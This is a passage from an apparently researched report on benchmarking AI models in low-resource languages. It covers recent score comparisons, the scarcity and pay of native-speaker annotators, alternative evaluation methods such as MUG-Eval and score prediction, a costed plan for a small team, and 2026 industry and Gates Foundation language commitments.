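| Kinyarwanda | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Guarani | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Quechua | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Fijian | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

The languages with the lowest scores improved most. Fijian rose from 0.38 to 0.62 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, and Quechua rose from 0.50 to 0.64 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kinyarwanda scores barely changed in either model family. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 have almost the same overall average, but Claude Fable 5 leads by nine points in Tigrinya and GPT-5.5 leads by four in Guarani.

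A team whose users write in Swahili or Yoruba now seems to have little reason to fine-tune a general-purpose assistant if it can pay for the largest models. A team that needs a small model, perhaps to run on a clinic's own computer where the internet is unreliable, has more reason to do so. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's table, still scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, and it can't run on a clinic's computer. Most low-resource languages don't appear in either table, so their speakers have no comparable evidence that the newest models have improved for them.

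A team that relies on a commercial model still needs to test it each time it changes. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 in six of the ten languages that *M-GATE* lists in this group, but its Kyrgyz score was six points lower. Some of that drop may be chance, but a Kyrgyz translation service that upgraded automatically could have got worse. Without a Kyrgyz test, its developers would have had to wait for users to complain.

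## How can the missing tests be supplied, and who is doing it?

A test needs people who can write good questions in the language and recognise bad answers, whereas a developer can add a language to a model by collecting more text. Most of these tests are missing because such people are scarce and get little money or credit for the work. Some newer methods take less of their time but measure less.

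### Why the tests are missing

Developers can produce models for small languages much faster than anyone can find qualified people to check them, which Marivate calls the annotation scarcity paradox. Chatbots have made this worse, because people who mark a chatbot's advice have to judge whether it is accurate, natural and suited to local life, whereas people who sort texts by topic only need to read the language. Governments have the same difficulty. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledges in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) that its joint test had few reviewers in some languages.

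Many annotators work for little or no pay. Large volunteer projects can cover many languages, but people drop out, and those who stay are often emigrants or people with good internet access. Marivate draws mainly on African research and his own experience in Africa, so the argument is less well documented for other regions.

Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 benchmarks and found that researchers created most of the datasets. Only eight benchmarks (16%) describe the annotators' backgrounds, and only 17 (33%) disclose pay. This makes it hard to tell whether a test reflects how people in the country speak, or to budget for a new one.

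Researchers also have little incentive to do this work. According to Marivate, competitions and leaderboards reward high scores rather than careful data, and grants often end before a project can maintain what it built. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, says companies and charities that collect language data for their own products rarely check it well enough for others to use.

Issaka and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 benchmarks that put spending between 2021 and 2024 at tens of millions of dollars, mostly on English and a few other large languages. Translating IrokoBench's inference test cost $356 to $550 per language. At those prices, $100,000 would pay for translating it into about 180 to 280 languages, if the translators could be found.

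### What one test cost in India

The clearest published pay rates come from Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that native speakers received 10 rupees (about 11 US cents) for each question they wrote or adapted, and 20 rupees for each evaluation of a chatbot's answers.

The 530 questions for each language cost about 5,300 rupees, or $60. Three models answered 270 of these questions, which gave 810 answers to rate and 810 pairs to compare. If one person handled each rating and comparison, the evaluations would cost 32,400 rupees, or about $370. These sums leave out recruitment, training, coordination and the researchers' own time, which probably cost far more.

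A rate per item doesn't show whether the pay was fair. A speaker who took five minutes per question would have earned 120 rupees an hour, or about $1.40.

### Five routes

Besides translating a test or collecting exams, developers have at least five ways to fill a gap.

| Route | What speakers do | Work needed to test another model |
|---|---|---|
| Design the test with its users | Choose topics, write questions, rate answers | Speakers rate the new answers |
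| Have a model write the items | Check and correct them | Almost none |
| Use tasks that need no labelled answers | Little or nothing | Computing only |
| Collect human preferences | Say which of two answers is better | Speakers compare the new answers |
| Predict the score | Nothing | Almost none |

### Designing a test with its users

Samiksha began with interviews at five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. The team grouped the interview responses into topics such as maternal health, chronic illness and access to clinics. Fifteen native speakers then wrote questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They also adapted real questions from the organisations' chatbot logs.

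The results are very different from exam questions. One speaker had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked if it was true. Another had dengue and had been told to eat papaya leaves. A translated medical exam would probably include neither question, but a health chatbot has to handle both.

Twenty-three speakers rated each reply for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note explaining each rating. The team wrote no reference answers, because doctors' time is expensive and many of the questions have no single right answer.

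The method has two weaknesses. The question writers were aged 19 to 36, 14 of the 15 had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly, so they probably differ from many of the patients the organisations serve. The raters were not doctors, and the accuracy rating recorded only whether the information seemed trustworthy, so a fluent answer with the wrong dose could score well. Anyone who copies the method for health should pay a clinician to check at least the riskiest answers.

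### Human preferences

The speakers also saw pairs of answers to the same question and chose the one they preferred. Comparing answers requires no answer key, and people often find it easier than giving a score. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. With 270 questions, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Hamna and colleagues set the same word limit for every model, since people and model judges may favour longer answers.

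Speakers preferred Alibaba's Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o, as a judge, preferred Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Both ranked Llama 3.1 405B last. For individual answers, the correlation between human and model ratings was about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two model judges. This may be partly because the model judges gave nearly everything top marks, which leaves little variation to compare. These results suggest that a model judge could help eliminate a weak candidate but not choose between the best two.

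That makes preference tests expensive to keep up. Whenever a developer releases a new model, speakers have to compare its answers again.

### Items that a model writes and speakers check

Checking a question takes less time than writing one, so several teams now have a model write the first draft. MultiWikiQA and IndicIFEval both use model-written drafts, but only IndicIFEval had speakers discard faulty items.

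The method works worst in the languages with the fewest tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite research in which models failed to produce meaningful text in some low-resource languages when asked to write common-sense questions. A speaker then has to rewrite almost every item and saves no time. A model may also score higher on questions written in its own style, so a test shouldn't be used to compare the model that wrote it with others.

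A small trial shows whether the method is worth using. If a speaker checks 100 randomly chosen drafts and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3%. If 40 are faulty, writing the questions by hand would be better.

### Tasks that need no labelled answers

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MUG-Eval*, avoid the answer key by making two copies of a model work together in the target language. There are three tasks:

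- **Twenty questions.** One copy knows a secret word. The other has a list of 100 candidates and asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find it.
- **Split reading test.** One copy sees a Belebele passage. The other sees the question and four options, and can ask up to ten yes-or-no questions.
- **Code reconstruction.** One copy describes a short Python program in the target language. The other rebuilds it from the description, and a program checks that it works.

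The copy that answers the yes-or-no questions does so in English, and another program checks that the rest is in the right language. These are percentage success rates for two models from 2024. The ten low-resource languages include Kyrgyz, Hausa, Somali and Yoruba.

| Task | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, ten low-resource languages | Qwen2.5 72B, English | Qwen2.5 72B, ten low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
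| Twenty questions | 76 | 45 | 72 | 11 |
| Split reading test | 86 | 59 | 80 | 37 |
| Code reconstruction | 88 | 75 | 85 | 49 |

The two models are almost level in English but far apart in the low-resource languages, so the tasks detect differences that an English test would miss. Scores on all three tasks correlated above 0.75 with Belebele, Global-MMLU and a third benchmark. As with the translated and native exams, the wide range of models explains some of that agreement, and one of the tasks is built from Belebele.

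Song and colleagues tested their method in 30 languages. They say it supports 2,102, which is the number their language-detection program can recognise. The word game also needs a translated word list, which they got from Google Translate, and the reading task needs a passage. When they replaced the passages with versions in five large languages, the rank correlation with the original results was 0.71, so the order of the languages changed somewhat. The bilingual dictionaries behind ChiKhaPo might supply word lists for many more languages, but nobody seems to have tried this.

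The tasks also don't measure how well a model writes. As in Hakimov and colleagues' dialogue games, clumsy wording earns full marks if the other copy of the model understands it. Song and colleagues read 160 of GPT-4o's conversations to see why it failed, but only in English and Korean. A high score in Somali is therefore weak evidence that a Somali speaker would be satisfied with the model.

### Predicting a score without a test

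The cheapest option is to estimate a model's score from what is known about the language and from the model's scores in others. A simple predictor might look like this:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log(amount of text) + *c* × similarity to tested languages

The computer learns *a*, *b* and *c* from languages that have scores, then uses them to predict the score of one that doesn't. *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (2022) lists possible inputs, including how much text in a language the model was trained on and how closely its grammar resembles that of the languages with labelled data. *ProxyLM* (Anugraha, Winata and colleagues, 2024) adds the scores of small models. This makes the computation up to 37 times faster, but the small models still need a test to be scored on, so the method doesn't replace a missing one.

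The amount of text available in a language seems to matter most to a model's accuracy. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) used features of each language to predict whether a model's accuracy for that language would be high, medium or low. Data availability was the best predictor, followed by similarity to English, and language family added little. However, the test asked questions about the languages' grammar and did not measure how well models use the languages.

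Mittal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Litmus (Re)Agent*, measured the error in such predictions. They collected published scores, hid some of them, and had an AI agent estimate the hidden ones from the remaining papers and a database of language features. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average error was about 10 points. It was 6 for translation, 14 for writing code and 20 for mathematics. The error was 9.4 when the papers included results for the same language and model family, and 11.7 when the only results for that family were in very different languages.

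An error of 10 points is too large for choosing between models. When Mittal and colleagues asked which model or language would do best, the agent was right only 21.6% of the time, while guessing among five plausible candidates would be right 20% of the time. The study also compared the agent only with other AI systems. It would be useful to test whether the agent beats predicting the average score for each task.

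The error for very different languages probably understates the error for untested ones, because the study could use only languages with published scores to check its predictions against. Untested languages usually have less text and may have an unusual script or spelling, so the formula has to be applied beyond the data it learned from. *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (2021) found that its predictor worked well only if the target language already had some scores. For a new language, it could often predict whether a change would raise or lower the score, but not the score itself.

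Related languages can also have very different scores. Swahili and Kinyarwanda are both Bantu languages, yet the model that Yu and colleagues started from scored 28 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in Swahili. Predicting the Kinyarwanda score from the Swahili one would therefore have given a figure that was far too high. Knowing the amount of training text in each language would have improved the prediction, but most developers don't publish it.

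Chang and Bafna plotted ChiKhaPo scores against the number of Wikipedia articles in each language and got trend lines with narrow error bands, so the average trend is well measured. Individual languages can still be far from the line, so a prediction from it is best used to decide which languages to test first.

### What a small team could build

Suppose a team wants to offer farming advice in one language and has a few good speakers but little money. The plan below assumes ten minutes to write a question, three to check one, and two and a half to write a short prompt or compare two answers. These times are rough guesses, so the team should time its first 20 items and adjust.

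1. **Use what exists.** Run any FLORES, Belebele or ChiKhaPo data for the language and drop models that can't translate simple sentences. Look for language exams for adult learners too. Lothritz (2025), in *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, found that scores on Luxembourgish exams helped to predict scores on other tasks.
2. **Choose the topics.** Spend an hour each with two or three organisations that advise farmers, and collect the questions people really ask.
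3. **Write 365 multiple-choice questions.** Five speakers write 73 each, which takes about 61 hours in total. Shuffle the options so that the right answer isn't always in the same place.
4. **Check them.** Two other speakers answer every question without seeing the key, which takes about 37 hours. Keep a question only if both choose the intended answer. UrduMMLU lost 18% of its exam-paper questions at a similar step, which would leave about 300 here.
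5. **Write 100 open prompts** in the way farmers would write or say them, which takes about four hours.
6. **Compare the best three models.** Two speakers judge every pair of answers to the open prompts. That makes 600 comparisons and takes about 25 hours. An agricultural adviser should read the answers for dangerous mistakes.
7. **Publish most of it.** Keep about 100 questions private as a check for contamination. State who the speakers were, what they earned and how often they disagreed.

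The speakers' work comes to about 127 hours. At $6 an hour it would cost about $760, and at $20 an hour about $2,530. A coordinator might need another 40 hours, and the adviser's fee is extra.

With 300 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The preference test has a margin of about 10 points, so a model that wins 65% of its comparisons is very probably better, while one that wins 55% may not be. These tests are precise enough to rule out a bad model or detect a large drop after an upgrade, but not to detect a two-point gain from fine-tuning.

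A team with less money should cut the number of questions before it cuts the checking. Marivate makes a similar case for one carefully verified dataset that serves a local need. Once the team has results from enough models, it can also use a statistical method called item response theory to find the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, and write more like them.

### What the companies have promised

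AI companies have made two public promises about languages in 2026. On 19 February, at the India AI Impact Summit, they announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian companies, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

In one of the two commitments, according to Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’*, the companies agreed to test their systems on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and to work with local groups on tests for under-represented languages. They kept the right to choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment as the first of its kind but note that it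 is not binding.

The commitment sets no number of languages, minimum score or deadline, and the companies don't have to publish their results. By contrast, they promised to publish statistics on how people use AI by the next summit. A company could meet the testing commitment with a translated exam in Hindi and Spanish, and the scores Anthropic already publishes would probably be more than enough.

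The second promise came on 21 September, when 60 organisations and individuals signed a statement coordinated by the Gates Foundation. Their goal, set out in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, is that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in AI will be able to use it "in their own language and voice". The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank and several groups that already build tests, such as AI Singapore, Masakhane and Karya, which ran the data work for Samiksha. Neither Meta nor Alibaba signed, although many projects for low-resource languages start from their open models.

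This statement is stronger on benchmarks. It calls on the signatories to set them and make sure model developers use them, and one of its four areas of work is "Tracking progress honestly". But it names no languages, tests or scores. It also doesn't define what being able to use an AI tool means, so a chatbot that replies in broken Hausa might count.

Measuring coverage by number of speakers also favours large languages. On the 2020 scale, the languages in classes 0 to 3 happen to have 3.4 billion speakers in total. Of these, 1.4 billion speak one of the 47 languages in classes 2 and 3, nearly all of which already have a test. If the coalition's list is similar, it could get about 40% of the way to its goal without adding a test in any new language.

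The coalition's partners will work out its structure and areas of work over the coming year, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), one of the signatories, has called on the developers among them to test their systems in low-resource languages. By September 2027, it should be possible to see whether the partners have chosen particular languages and tests.
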